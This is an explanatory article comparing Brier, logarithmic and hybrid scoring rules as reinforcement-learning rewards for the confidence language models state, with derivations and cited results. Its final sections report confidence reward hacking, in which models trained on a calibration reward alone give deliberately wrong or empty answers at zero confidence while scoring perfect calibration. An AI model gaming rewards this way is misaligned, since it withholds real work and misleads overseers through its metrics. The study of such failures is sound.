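# Brier score versus logarithmic score as reinforcement-learning rewards for confidence

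## How a model is rewarded for the confidence it states

A large language model can state, as a number, how likely its answer is to be correct, and people can use that number to decide which answers to check. Without special training, the number is a poor guide. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (*Rewarding Doubt*, 2025) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model factual questions and found that it mostly rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10, while 63% of its answers were right.

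Reinforcement learning can train the confidence a model states. The model produces a response, a program converts the response into a score (the reward), and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make responses with higher rewards more likely. For stated confidence, the reward is usually one of two formulas from the theory of forecasting. The Brier score penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. Both give the highest average reward when the stated probability is accurate, but they penalise confident mistakes very differently.

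### From a question to a policy update

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduced RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which serves as the example here. In one of its training sets, each question comes with eight paragraphs of text, of which two, one or none are relevant to the answer. The model writes its reasoning, a short answer, a passage about what might be wrong with that answer, and finally a number between 0 and 1. Tags separate these parts so that a script can extract them. The whole sampled response is called a *rollout*, and the number at its end, for example 0.8, is the *stated confidence*, q.

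A grader, usually a short program, compares the answer with a reference and returns the *outcome*, a, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues require an exact string match on this dataset; Bani-Harouni and colleagues, on trivia questions, accept an answer whose word overlap with a reference is high enough. The choice matters because training fits q to the grader's verdict, including its mistakes. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists this noise among the limitations of its experiments.

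RLCR gives a *correctness reward* a of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between a and the stated confidence q. At q = 0.8, a right answer scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and a wrong answer scores −0.64. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two limiting cases, in which a right answer stated with q = 1 scores the maximum of 1 and a wrong answer stated with q = 0 scores 0.

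The optimiser compares a reward of 0.96 with a *baseline*, an estimate of what the model would normally earn on this question. The reward minus the baseline is the *advantage*. The update makes the response's tokens (word fragments) more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction.

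Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind RLCR, samples several rollouts on the same question and uses their mean reward as the baseline. For example, if two of four rollouts are right, with stated confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, and two are wrong, at 0.8 and 0.3, the rewards are 0.96, 0.84, −0.64 and −0.09. Subtracting their mean of about 0.27 gives advantages of +0.69, +0.57, −0.91 and −0.36. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, so one rollout makes the model more likely to state 0.8 and another makes it less likely, by a larger amount. With half the answers right, the ideal confidence would be 0.5, yet this update favours 0.6 and disfavours 0.3 because 0.6 happened to accompany a right answer and 0.3 a wrong one. Only the average over many rollouts moves the stated confidence in the right direction. Damani and colleagues sample 32 per question.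 They also omit the standard GRPO step of dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm, uses a value function as its baseline: a learned predictor of the reward to expect from the text so far. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SaySelf*, write out the quantity that PPO maximises, averaged over tokens:

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

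Here A is the advantage and ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced the rollout. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 20% does not increase the objective further, which limits how far a single batch can move the model. GRPO uses the same clipping. *Clipping the confidence* is a separate operation that moves q to the nearest value in a range such as 0.01 to 0.99 before scoring it.

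The optimiser can train only part of a rollout. Bani-Harouni and colleagues, who use PPO, let the model answer first, freeze the answer, and then train only the tokens that express the confidence. Their reward therefore does not directly train the model to change its answers.

### Why a reward for correctness leaves the number untrained

Without its squared term, the RLCR reward is the standard one for reasoning models, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The *true success probability* p is how often answers of this kind, given in this situation, are correct. The expected reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, which does not depend on the stated confidence q. A model therefore gets the same expected reward whether it writes 0.1, 0.8 or 1 after every answer. If the number comes after the answer, the reward is already fixed when the model writes it, so the updates to the number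 average out to zero. The number can still change through sampling noise and as a side effect of changes to the rest of the response.

The probability p can lie between 0 and 1 even though a written answer is either right or wrong. As Damani and colleagues note in a footnote, a predictor with limited information or computation can be uncertain about an outcome that is already fixed. If a model answers 700 of a thousand similar questions correctly and has no way to tell the questions apart, it should write 0.7 for each.

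A correctness-only reward, as Tan and colleagues define it, favours neither overconfidence nor underconfidence. Because it ignores the stated confidence q, a model could always write 0.2 without losing reward. Yet on a set of mathematics problems, their model trained with this reward was more overconfident than models trained with a Brier term. The most likely reason is that models start out overconfident and a reward that ignores q does not correct this.

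A second explanation comes from models that assign a probability to each option in a fixed list. If such a model samples its choice and receives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, its expected reward is the probability it gave to the right option. *SanSi* (2026) points out that this expected reward is largest when all the probability is on one option, so the reward trains the answer and not the probability. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) expects overconfidence from this kind of training for the same reason. The argument is sound for option probabilities. A more concentrated choice may well also lead the model to write a higher confidence number, but the argument does not show this, because the model writes that number as a string after it has chosen.

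There is a more direct cause when the reward comes from human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer, scores each response. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) took pairs of identical responses and added a high confidence (7 to 10) to one copy and a low confidence (0 to 3) to the other. For responses that people had preferred, one widely available reward model scored the high-confidence copy above the other in 2,884 cases and below it in 89. For responses that people had rejected, the split was 2,598 to 374. Unlike the reward from a grader that reads only the answer, this reward depends on q, and it tends to be higher when q is high, whether the answer is good or bad.

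### Proper scoring rules

Training the number therefore requires a reward that depends on q and is highest for the right q. But nobody observes p. Bani-Harouni and colleagues say they use reinforcement learning for this reason, since supervised training would need a target value for every answer, and developers would have to approximate those targets. Scoring rules avoid the problem because they need only the outcome a.

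A *proper scoring rule* is a reward R(q, a) whose expected value,

$$E(q) = p\,R(q,1) + (1-p)\,R(q,0),$$

is highest when q = p, for every p. It is *strictly proper* if no other q does as well. The word "strictly" matters here. Under a correctness reward every q ties for the best, including q = p, so it counts as proper in the weak sense while teaching nothing about confidence.

Some rules that seem to reward calibration fail the test. Suppose a developer penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, |q − a|. At p = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while stating 1 gives only 0.3. The expected penalty is linear in q, so the best number is always 0 or 1, and the model learns to exaggerate its certainty.

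Squaring the distance repairs this. The *Brier reward* is −(q − a)², which lies between −1 and 0. Its expected value and derivative are

$$E(q) = -p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2,$$
$$E'(q) = 2p(1-q) - 2(1-p)q = 2(p-q).$$

The derivative is positive below p and negative above it, so q = p is the only maximum.

The *log reward* is ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It is at most 0 and has no lower bound. For p strictly between 0 and 1,

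$$E(q) = p\ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q),$$
$$E'(q) = \frac{p}{q} - \frac{1-p}{1-q} = \frac{p-q}{q(1-q)},$$

and again the sign changes once, at q = p. Bani-Harouni and colleagues give the same proof and add that the second derivative is negative throughout. In the rollout with q = 0.8, the log reward comes to −0.22 if the answer is right and −1.61 if it is wrong, against −0.04 and −0.64 for the Brier reward.

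Both derivatives contain the factor p − q. The logarithmic one also divides by q(1 − q), which approaches zero as q approaches 0 or 1. Most of the practical differences between the rules come from that denominator.

The sign and scale of these scores vary across the literature, without changing which stated confidence is optimal. Damani and colleagues, like many other papers, define both scores as losses to be minimised, so the scores take a minus sign when used as rewards. Forecasters who give a probability to every possible outcome often sum the squared errors over all of them, which doubles the Brier score of a yes-or-no question.

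### Where the rules come from, and who uses which

Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau proposed the Brier score in 1950, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He opens the paper by complaining that meteorologists had argued for more than half a century over how to grade a forecast, largely because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both cite a 2007 paper by Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery for the general theory. That paper characterises the whole family of proper rules.

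The Brier score is more common than the logarithmic score in methods for language models. Xu and colleagues used it for SaySelf, with the reward 1 − 2(a − q)². This is the Brier reward doubled and shifted up by 1, which doesn't change the optimum. SaySelf has no separate reward for a correct answer. Before the reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues fine-tune the model on confidence labels derived by sampling 100 responses to each question and measuring how many agree.

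RLCR adds the correctness reward to the Brier term, and Damani and colleagues prove that the combination still favours the answer most likely to be right. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps this sum and also uses the confidence the model expresses about its reasoning. Rewarding Doubt is the main example of a method that uses the logarithmic score. It clips the confidence before scoring because ln 0 is undefined. Tan and colleagues also list a method that applies a log reward to each sentence of a longer text. They observe that the earlier methods using either rule, including SaySelf and Rewarding Doubt, treated accuracy as secondary, and they credit RLCR with being the first to train reasoning and calibration together successfully.

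### Measuring the result

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. It is usually measured by the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which groups answers into bins by confidence (Damani and colleagues use ten) and averages the absolute gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. *Calibration bias* is accuracy minus average confidence over all answers, so a negative value means overconfidence. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking rather than calibration. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

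Consider ten answers, seven of them right, and three ways of attaching numbers to them.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Calibration bias | AUROC | Mean Brier reward | Mean log reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 1 on five (all right), 0.4 on five (two right) | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | −0.12 | −0.34 |
| 1 on all ten | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.50 | −0.30 | minus infinity |

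The model that writes 0.7 every time is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. ECE cannot distinguish it from the model that separates five safe answers from five doubtful ones, but both scoring rules can, because they reward confidence that is informative as well as accurate on average. Bani-Harouni and colleagues saw this problem on one of their test sets, where training left ECE about the same but clearly raised AUROC. They warn that a model that always expresses moderate confidence can look well calibrated.

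Papers do not always compute ECE the same way. The formula Xu and colleagues give for it averages |a − q| over individual answers without binning them, which is the improper rule described above. For the ten answers, this formula gives 0.42 to the calibrated model that always writes 0.7 and 0.30 to the model that always writes 1. Lower is better, so the overconfident model gets the better score.

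After correctness-only training, the model of Damani and colleagues answered 63.0% of the questions correctly on HotpotQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that always stated a confidence of 1 would have the same ECE and AUROC, so the trained model probably stated a confidence at or near 1 for almost every answer. The model was already overconfident before reinforcement learning, with an ECE of 0.53 at 39.7% accuracy. Training reduced the ECE on HotpotQA by raising accuracy while stated confidence stayed too high. On six other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

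## What each rule charges for a confident error

A model that reports a confidence q near 1 after almost every answer will do so after some wrong ones. For a wrong answer, the Brier reward is −q² and the log reward is ln(1 − q), so the penalties are q² and −ln(1 − q). The table compares these with the much smaller penalties for a right answer, (1 − q)² and −ln q.

| Stated confidence q | Brier charge, wrong answer | Log charge, wrong answer | Brier charge, right answer | Log charge, right answer |
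|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.20 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

Raising the confidence in a wrong answer from 0.9 to 1 increases the Brier penalty by only 0.19, to its maximum. Under the log rule, each additional nine (from 0.9 to 0.99, then to 0.999) adds ln 10, or about 2.30, to the penalty.

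Part of this difference is only a matter of units. Multiplying the Brier reward by seven would bring its charge at 0.999 up to the logarithmic one without changing which report is best. The shape is another matter. As Tan and colleagues show, building on results from the 1960s, every smooth proper rule follows one pattern. A small increase dq in the stated confidence changes the reward by

$$+(1-q)\,C(q)\,dq \ \text{ if the answer is right}, \qquad -q\,C(q)\,dq \ \text{ if it is wrong},$$

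where C(q) is never negative. For the Brier reward C(q) is 2 everywhere, and for the log reward it is 1/(q(1 − q)).

Under both rules, a small increase in confidence at q = 0.9 loses nine times as much on a wrong answer as it gains on a right one, so a model that is right nine times in ten breaks even on average from that increase. The rules differ in C, which scales both the gain and the loss. The logarithmic C is twice the Brier one at q = 0.5, about 5.6 times at 0.9, 50 times at 0.99 and 500 times at 0.999.

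### The average cost of a misstatement

The table gives the price of a single error. A developer who wants to know how strongly a rule pushes q towards p needs the *expected shortfall*, the average reward a model loses by stating q when the true success probability is p. (Tan and colleagues call it the miscalibration penalty.)

For the Brier reward, the expected value given earlier multiplies out to

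$$E(q) = -p + 2pq - q^2.$$

At q = p this is −p + p². Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$E(p)-E(q) = p^2 - 2pq + q^2 = (p-q)^2.$$

Only the distance between p and q matters. Saying 0.6 instead of 0.5 costs 0.01, and so does saying 1 instead of 0.9.

For the log reward the same subtraction gives

$$E(p)-E(q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure in information theory of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. It is zero when q = p, positive otherwise, and infinite if q is 0 or 1 while p is not.

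The function C connects the two formulas. Weighting the changes for right and wrong answers by p and 1 − p shows that the expected reward has slope (p − x)C(x) at a stated confidence x. The shortfall is that slope added up over the distance between the report and the truth:

$$E(p)-E(q) = \int_q^p (p-x)\,C(x)\,dx \;\approx\; \tfrac12\,C(q)\,(p-q)^2 \quad\text{for } q \text{ near } p.$$

C is the curvature of the expected reward at its peak, with the sign dropped. A large C means a sharp peak, where even small misstatements lower the expected reward a lot. The approximation ½C(p − q)² is exact for the Brier reward, where C = 2. For the log reward, it is good only while 1/(q(1 − q)) stays roughly constant between q and p, which it doesn't near 0 or 1.

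Suppose the true probability is p = 0.9 and the model states either 0.99 or 0.81, an error of 0.09 in each case. Under the Brier rule, either error lowers the expected reward by 0.0081. Under the log rule, stating 0.99 lowers it by 0.144 and stating 0.81 lowers it by 0.031, so the penalty for overstatement is nearly five times as large. The approximation, evaluated at 0.9, would give 0.045 for both. It is inaccurate here because the curvature rises from 6.5 at 0.81 to 101 at 0.99.

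Below 0.5, the log rule penalizes understating the probability more than overstating it by the same amount. At p = 0.1, stating 0.01 adds 0.144 to the expected penalty, while stating 0.19 adds 0.031. In general, the rule penalizes an error towards the nearer end of the scale more than an equal error towards the farther end. The upper end matters more for models that are mostly overconfident, but the rule does not single out overconfidence.

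### Is the logarithmic charge too harsh?

Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* ("quadratic" is another name for the Brier rule), objected that the log score is hypersensitive to small differences between probabilities near zero. This applies to confident errors, because a model that reports 0.999 and is wrong assigned only 0.001 to the outcome that occurred.

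An extreme example shows the force of the objection. Suppose answers of some kind are right 9,999 times in 10,000. A model that reports a confidence of 1 for them is off by 0.0001, but its expected log shortfall is infinite. A model that reports 0.01 is almost exactly wrong, but its shortfall is 4.60, so it scores better under the log rule. Under the Brier rule, the shortfall is 0.00000001 for the first model and 0.98 for the second, which is surely the more sensible ranking.

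The same property lets a few answers largely determine an average. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), a paper on confidence estimates for AI agents, points out that under a penalty of ln(1 − q), one failed attempt with near-certain confidence can dominate the score. For example, a hundred answers stated at 0.7, of which 70 are right, have a total Brier penalty of 21 and a total log penalty of 61. Adding one wrong answer stated at 0.9999 raises the Brier total to 22 and the log total to 70. If that answer had been stated at 1, the log total would be infinite.

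Defenders of the log score can answer that calling the difference "small" assumes the point in dispute. Although 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, the first allows ten times as many errors as the second. Suppose a model states 0.999 for answers that are right 99% of the time. The Brier shortfall is 0.000081, the same as for stating 0.509 when the true probability is 0.5. The log shortfall is 0.0141 in the first case and 0.00016 in the second, a ratio of 87.

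Which of these is right depends on how people use the reported confidence. Suppose one wrong answer does someone as much harm as 500 right answers do good. They should accept answers that are 99.9% reliable and reject answers that are 99% reliable. If 0.99 is overstated as 0.999, they accept answers they should reject, and each one loses them on average the value of about four right answers (0.99 − 0.01 × 500 = −4.01). Overstating 0.5 as 0.509 can mislead only people whose cut-off lies between those two numbers, and they lose at most 0.018 of the value of a right answer. The log rule's relative penalties for the two overstatements are therefore much more appropriate when errors do this much harm, but Selten's complaint stands when nobody would act differently on 0.99 and 0.999.

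Some other arguments for the log score are weaker here than in forecasting generally. One is *locality*, which means that the score depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. The log score is always local, whereas with three or more possible outcomes the Brier score also depends on how the forecaster spread the remaining probability. But a stated confidence concerns only two outcomes, right and wrong, and the probability of one fixes the probability of the other. Every rule is therefore local in this case, so locality is no reason to prefer the log score.

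*Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* finds that the Brier rule does poorly compared with the log rule at ranking forecasters after the event. The two rules always agree on a single right-or-wrong question, because both penalties grow as q moves further from the outcome, but they can disagree over a set of questions. If one model gives two wrong answers at 0.75 each, and another gives them at 0.99 and 0.3, the total Brier penalties are 1.13 and 1.07, while the total log penalties are 2.77 and 4.96. The second model does better under the Brier rule, and the first does better under the log rule. The same paper finds that in many situations the log rule is the least distorted by a nonlinear utility function, such as that of a forecaster who dislikes risk. This matters for people paid by score, but it matters little for an optimiser that maximises the average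 reward itself.

One argument for the log score still holds when there are only two outcomes. The sum of a model's log rewards is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole record of right and wrong answers, so the difference between two models' totals measures how strongly the record supports one over the other. This is a good reason to report the log score when comparing finished models, but a weaker reason to train with it.

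McCutcheon argues that the logarithmic rule ought to be "at least the clear favorite" for measuring the accuracy of beliefs, and rejects the common view that each rule has its merits and the application should decide. For training rewards, the common view looks right to the extent that applications differ in how much harm an error does, and that dependence can be made exact.

### From the cost of errors to a reward: the Brier-log hybrid

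Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, start with a person deciding whether to use a model's answer. The person uses it if the model's stated confidence is at least a threshold t between 0 and 1. Using a right answer is worth 1, using a wrong one is worth −t/(1 − t), and not using the answer is worth 0. Tan and colleagues trace this payoff to a proposal by Kalai and colleagues for grading tests.

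A right answer gains 1 point and an error loses t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence threshold for using an answer. Using an answer with success probability p is therefore worth p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive exactly when p exceeds t. At t = 0.5, an error loses as much as a right answer gains. At 0.99 it loses 99 times as much, and at 0.999 it loses 999 times as much. The defenders' reply to Selten follows from this formula.

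A developer rarely knows the threshold of every user, so Wu and colleagues average over all of them, with every t equally likely. Only people with t below q use the answer. The average value of a right answer is therefore

$$\int_0^q 1\,dt = q,$$

and the average value of a wrong one is

$$-\int_0^q \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = q+\ln(1-q).$$

These two expressions are the *Brier-log hybrid*. Wu and colleagues call it the Behavioral Alignment Score and use it to evaluate finished models; Tan and colleagues gave it the hybrid name and trained models with it. Its expected value is q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), with derivative

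$$1-\frac{1-p}{1-q}=\frac{p-q}{1-q}.$$

The sign changes only at q = p, so the rule is strictly proper for any p below 1. Its curvature is 1/(1 − q).

A wrong answer earns q + ln(1 − q). For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q − q²/2, so the reward is about −q²/2, half the Brier penalty. Near q = 1, the logarithm dominates. A wrong answer earns −0.19 at q = 0.5, −1.40 at 0.9, −3.62 at 0.99 and −5.91 at 0.999. A right answer always earns between 0 and 1.

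Wu and colleagues also allow unequal weights w(t) on the thresholds, and prove that truthful reporting remains the unique optimum for any weighting that is positive almost everywhere. This makes it possible to translate other rewards back into assumptions about users. The weights are the slope of the reward for a right answer. RLCR's reward for a right answer is 1 − (1 − q)², with slope 2(1 − q). Putting w(t) = 2(1 − t) into the formula for a wrong answer gives

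$$-\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -q^2,$$

which is RLCR's reward for an error. Training with it amounts to serving a population in which tolerant users are common and strict ones rare. Only 1% of the weight lies on thresholds above 0.9, and 0.01% on thresholds above 0.99. Under the hybrid's equal weights the shares are 10% and 1%.

The same calculation for the log reward gives w(t) = 1/t. Above t = 0.9 these weights stay between 1 and 1.11, so the log reward and the hybrid create nearly the same incentives there. Near zero the log weights grow without limit, and their total is infinite. This amounts to assuming that users who would accept almost any answer are immensely numerous, which is hard to defend as a description of real users. The large weights near zero are also why the log rule heavily penalizes a right answer stated with q close to 0, while the hybrid penalizes it only slightly.

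The choice between the rules depends on who will use the confidence. If it will be used to send doubtful answers to a human checker, with a cut-off somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9, the Brier reward already provides incentives in the right range, and a logarithmic tail mainly adds variance to the reward. If some users will tolerate only one error in several hundred, the Brier reward gives the model almost no incentive to be accurate at the confidence levels they need.

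Wu and colleagues' benchmark of twelve models shows how much extremely confident errors matter for current models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same accuracy (19.4% and 20.2%) and almost the same calibration error (68.1% and 68.8%), but Llama's hybrid score was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama giving more wrong answers with confidence extremely close to 1. Putting more weight on strict users widens such gaps. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o scored −5.06 with equal weights, −9.51 with w(t) = 2t and −13.61 with w(t) = 3t², while Grok-3 scored 0.21, 0.10 and 0.06 with the same weights.

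The size of the worst penalties depends on where confidence is capped before scoring. Wu and colleagues cap it at 0.9999, so a wrong answer stated at 100% confidence receives a reward of −8.21. With a cap of 0.999, the reward would have been −5.91.

In the benchmark, the hybrid and log scores also agree closely across models and tasks, because both totals consist mostly of the ln(1 − q) terms from confident errors. They would diverge for underconfident models. Wu and colleagues give the example of two models that each answer one question correctly and one incorrectly. The first states a confidence of 0.999 both times, and the second states 0.001. Both have an average log loss of 3.45, but their hybrid scores are −2.45 and 0.0005.

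The log score gives 0.99 on a wrong answer the same penalty as 0.01 on a right one. In that sense, Wu and colleagues are right to conclude that it penalises overconfidence and underconfidence symmetrically. But it penalises overstating p differently from understating it by the same amount, as the example at p = 0.9 showed. The next table compares how the three rules penalise these equal misstatements.

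| True p | Stated q | Brier shortfall | Log shortfall | Hybrid shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.0081 | 0.144 | 0.140 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.0081 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.040 | 0.087 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.040 | 0.087 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.0081 | 0.031 | 0.0048 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0081 | 0.144 | 0.0042 |

The hybrid penalizes overstatement more than understatement in every pair, though only slightly more at p = 0.1. The log rule does so only when p is above 0.5.

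### Ordering rewards from overconfident to underconfident

Tan and colleagues use this comparison to define two biases. A reward has *underconfidence bias* if it penalizes stating p + δ more than stating p − δ, for every p and every δ that keeps both numbers between 0 and 1. It has *overconfidence bias* if it always penalizes stating p + δ less. These terms describe the reward, and a model trained on it may or may not have the same bias.

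They prove a test for the bias that uses the second derivative of the expected reward, but for the rewards they use, checking the curvature C(q) is quicker. The shortfall is the integral of the distance from p times the curvature, taken over the interval between p and the report. If C(q) rises with q, the curvature is greater above p than below it, so overstating p loses more reward than understating it by the same amount. If C(q) falls, understating p loses more.

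They then arrange rewards in a line, adding two families of their own to fill the gaps. Each family has a strength parameter, here called m, which can be any positive number.

| Reward, from the overconfident end | Curvature C(q) | Which misstatement costs more |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 0 | neither costs anything |
| Overconfidence-m | falls; m + 1 times as large at q = 0 as at q = 1 | understatement |
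| Correctness reward plus Brier reward (RLCR) | 2 | neither |
| Underconfidence-m | rises; m + 1 times as large at q = 1 as at q = 0 | overstatement |
| Brier-log hybrid | 1/(1 − q), rising without limit | overstatement |

With m = 4, the curvature at one end is five times that at the other. At p = 0.9, the Overconfidence-4 penalty is 0.0033 for stating 0.99 and 0.0037 for stating 0.81. The corresponding Underconfidence-4 penalties are 0.0235 and 0.0166. Both asymmetries are mild compared with that of the hybrid, which has penalties of 0.140 and 0.026.

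Both families become the RLCR reward as m shrinks to zero. As m grows, the underconfidence family approaches the hybrid and the overconfidence family approaches the bare correctness reward. The overconfidence family's limit is why the correctness reward is at the far end, although it has no bias of its own.

The plain log reward does not belong in the line, because Tan and colleagues admit only rewards under which a deliberately wrong answer is never advantageous, and the log reward fails that condition. Its shape would also exclude it, since its curvature falls until q = 0.5 and then rises. It penalizes overstating confidence more than understating it by the same amount when an answer is probably right, and does the reverse when an answer is probably wrong.

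### Whether a model gains by shading its report

All the rewards in the line except the bare correctness reward are strictly proper, so a model that knows p maximizes its expected reward by stating p, whichever way the reward is biased. Tan and colleagues suggest that the bias matters when the model is unsure of p. They write that such a model has an incentive to be underconfident under a reward with underconfidence bias, and overconfident under one with overconfidence bias. The idea is intuitive, since erring in the less heavily penalized direction seems safer.

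For uncertainty about p, the suggestion is wrong. Suppose a model cannot tell whether an answer belongs to a kind that is right 99% of the time or to a kind that is right 81% of the time, and both are equally likely. For a given report q, its expected reward is the average of

$$0.99\,R(q,1)+0.01\,R(q,0) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.81\,R(q,1)+0.19\,R(q,0),$$

which is 0.9 R(q,1) + 0.1 R(q,0). That is the expected reward for p = 0.9, and every strictly proper rule makes 0.9 the best report. Under the hybrid, stating 0.9 earns 0.670 on average, and shading down to 0.85 earns 0.660.

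The calculation works for any uncertainty about p and any proper rule, because the expected reward is linear in p, as it is in Tan and colleagues' definition. Only the average of the possible values of p affects the expected reward, so the best report is that average. A margin of safety would help only if the reward compared q with p itself rather than with the outcome.

The logarithmic rewards' lean toward underconfidence matters when the report is noisy. A language model samples its number as text, so the same state of knowledge may produce 0.85 one time and 0.95 another. Suppose p = 0.9 and the model can choose a centre for its reports, but each report lands 0.05 above or below that centre with equal chance. Under the Brier reward the best centre is 0.9, since the noise lowers the expected reward by the same amount wherever the centre lies. Under the log reward it is about 0.881, and under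 the hybrid about 0.879. A model trained to the optimum with that much noise would therefore be underconfident by about two percentage points under either logarithmic reward. Noise is a more plausible explanation than uncertainty about p for why the calibration bias of Tan and colleagues' trained models mostly followed their ordering.

A coarse scale has a similar effect. If a model only writes 0.9 or 0.99, then 0.99 earns the higher expected Brier reward when p exceeds 0.945, the midpoint. Under the log and hybrid rewards, the threshold is about 0.96.

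The bias also matters when a model has limited capacity, though its direction is less obvious. If the model can't tell two kinds of question apart, its best shared confidence is still their average accuracy. The bias matters only when the limitation links confidences that should differ. For example, a model might answer 95% of one kind of question correctly and 55% of another, equally common kind. It can tell them apart but can't move their confidences more than 0.2 apart. Under the Brier reward, it does best with 0.85 and 0.65, whose average of 0.75 matches its accuracy. Under the hybrid, which has the strongest underconfidence bias, it does best with 0.9 and 0.7, whose average of 0.80 makes it overconfident.

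This happens because misfits count in proportion to the reward's curvature. The hybrid's curvature is 10 at 0.9 and 3.3 at 0.7, so the model fits the safer questions closely, understating them by 0.05, and overstates the doubtful ones by 0.15. Noise has the opposite effect because it spreads reports too widely, and the reward penalizes the ones that are too high most heavily. A developer who chooses a reward from the underconfident end to correct an overconfident model therefore needs to know whether the model's confidences vary too much or too little. If they vary too little, the reward can make the model more overconfident.

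## Adding a reward for correct answers, and how much weight confidence can bear

The expected shortfall applies after the model has answered, when p is fixed and only q can change. When reinforcement learning trains the whole response, the model can change p too. Raising p takes skill, but any model can lower it to zero by writing "Unknown" or nonsense, and a stated confidence of 0 is then exactly right. *Confidence reward hacking* means giving a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero because that earns a higher reward than an honest attempt.

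### Why neither rule works alone

Setting q = p in the formulas for the expected reward gives the average reward for an honest attempt, which is −p(1 − p) under the Brier rule and p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) under the log rule. Both are negative unless p is 0 or 1. A deliberately wrong answer with q = 0 gets a reward of 0, the maximum under either rule. For a model that is right 90% of the time, an honest attempt averages −0.09 per question under the Brier rule and −0.33 under the log rule.

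Models learn this quickly. Damani and colleagues started with a model that had reached 63.0% accuracy on HotpotQA through correctness-only training, then trained it further with the Brier reward alone, applied to the whole response. Its accuracy fell to zero, and it produced empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues trained a smaller model on four datasets with each rule alone, and its accuracy never exceeded 0.03% on any of them.

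Calibration metrics do not reveal this failure. The collapsed model in Damani et al. had an ECE and a mean squared error of 0.00, both perfect scores. Readers therefore need to see accuracy alongside any calibration result.

### When an honest attempt pays

Let f(q) be the total reward for a right answer stated with confidence q, and g(q) the total reward for a wrong one. Suppose that the pair is proper, so that a model with success probability p does best by stating p. Its expected reward is then

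$$V(p) = p\,f(p) + (1-p)\,g(p).$$

A model has no reason to sabotage its answers if V rises with p. Differentiating gives

$$V'(p) = f(p) - g(p) + \big[\,p\,f'(p) + (1-p)\,g'(p)\,\big].$$

The bracket is the slope of the expected reward with respect to the stated confidence, taken at q = p. Because the reward is proper, q = p is a maximum, so that slope is zero. What remains is

$$V'(p) = f(p) - g(p).$$

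The honest expected reward rises with p exactly where a right answer earns more than a wrong answer stated with the same confidence.

As confidence q rises, f rises at the rate (1 − q)C(q) and g falls at the rate qC(q), where C(q) is the curvature from the previous section. The gap f − g therefore widens at the rate C(q), which is never negative, so the gap is smallest at q = 0. If a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at q = 0, it does so at every confidence. Otherwise, V falls from p = 0 to a *turning point*, where f = g, and rises afterwards.

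Giving up with q = 0 earns g(0), and an honest attempt earns more than that only above a *break-even point*, which is some way above the turning point. Below the turning point, even a slightly worse answer earns more. Between the two points, a slightly worse answer earns less, but giving up completely still earns more than trying. A model in that range has to sample some answers that give up completely before training can reinforce them, which may be one reason why hacking does not always appear where the incentive exists.

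### Brier and log rewards at different weights

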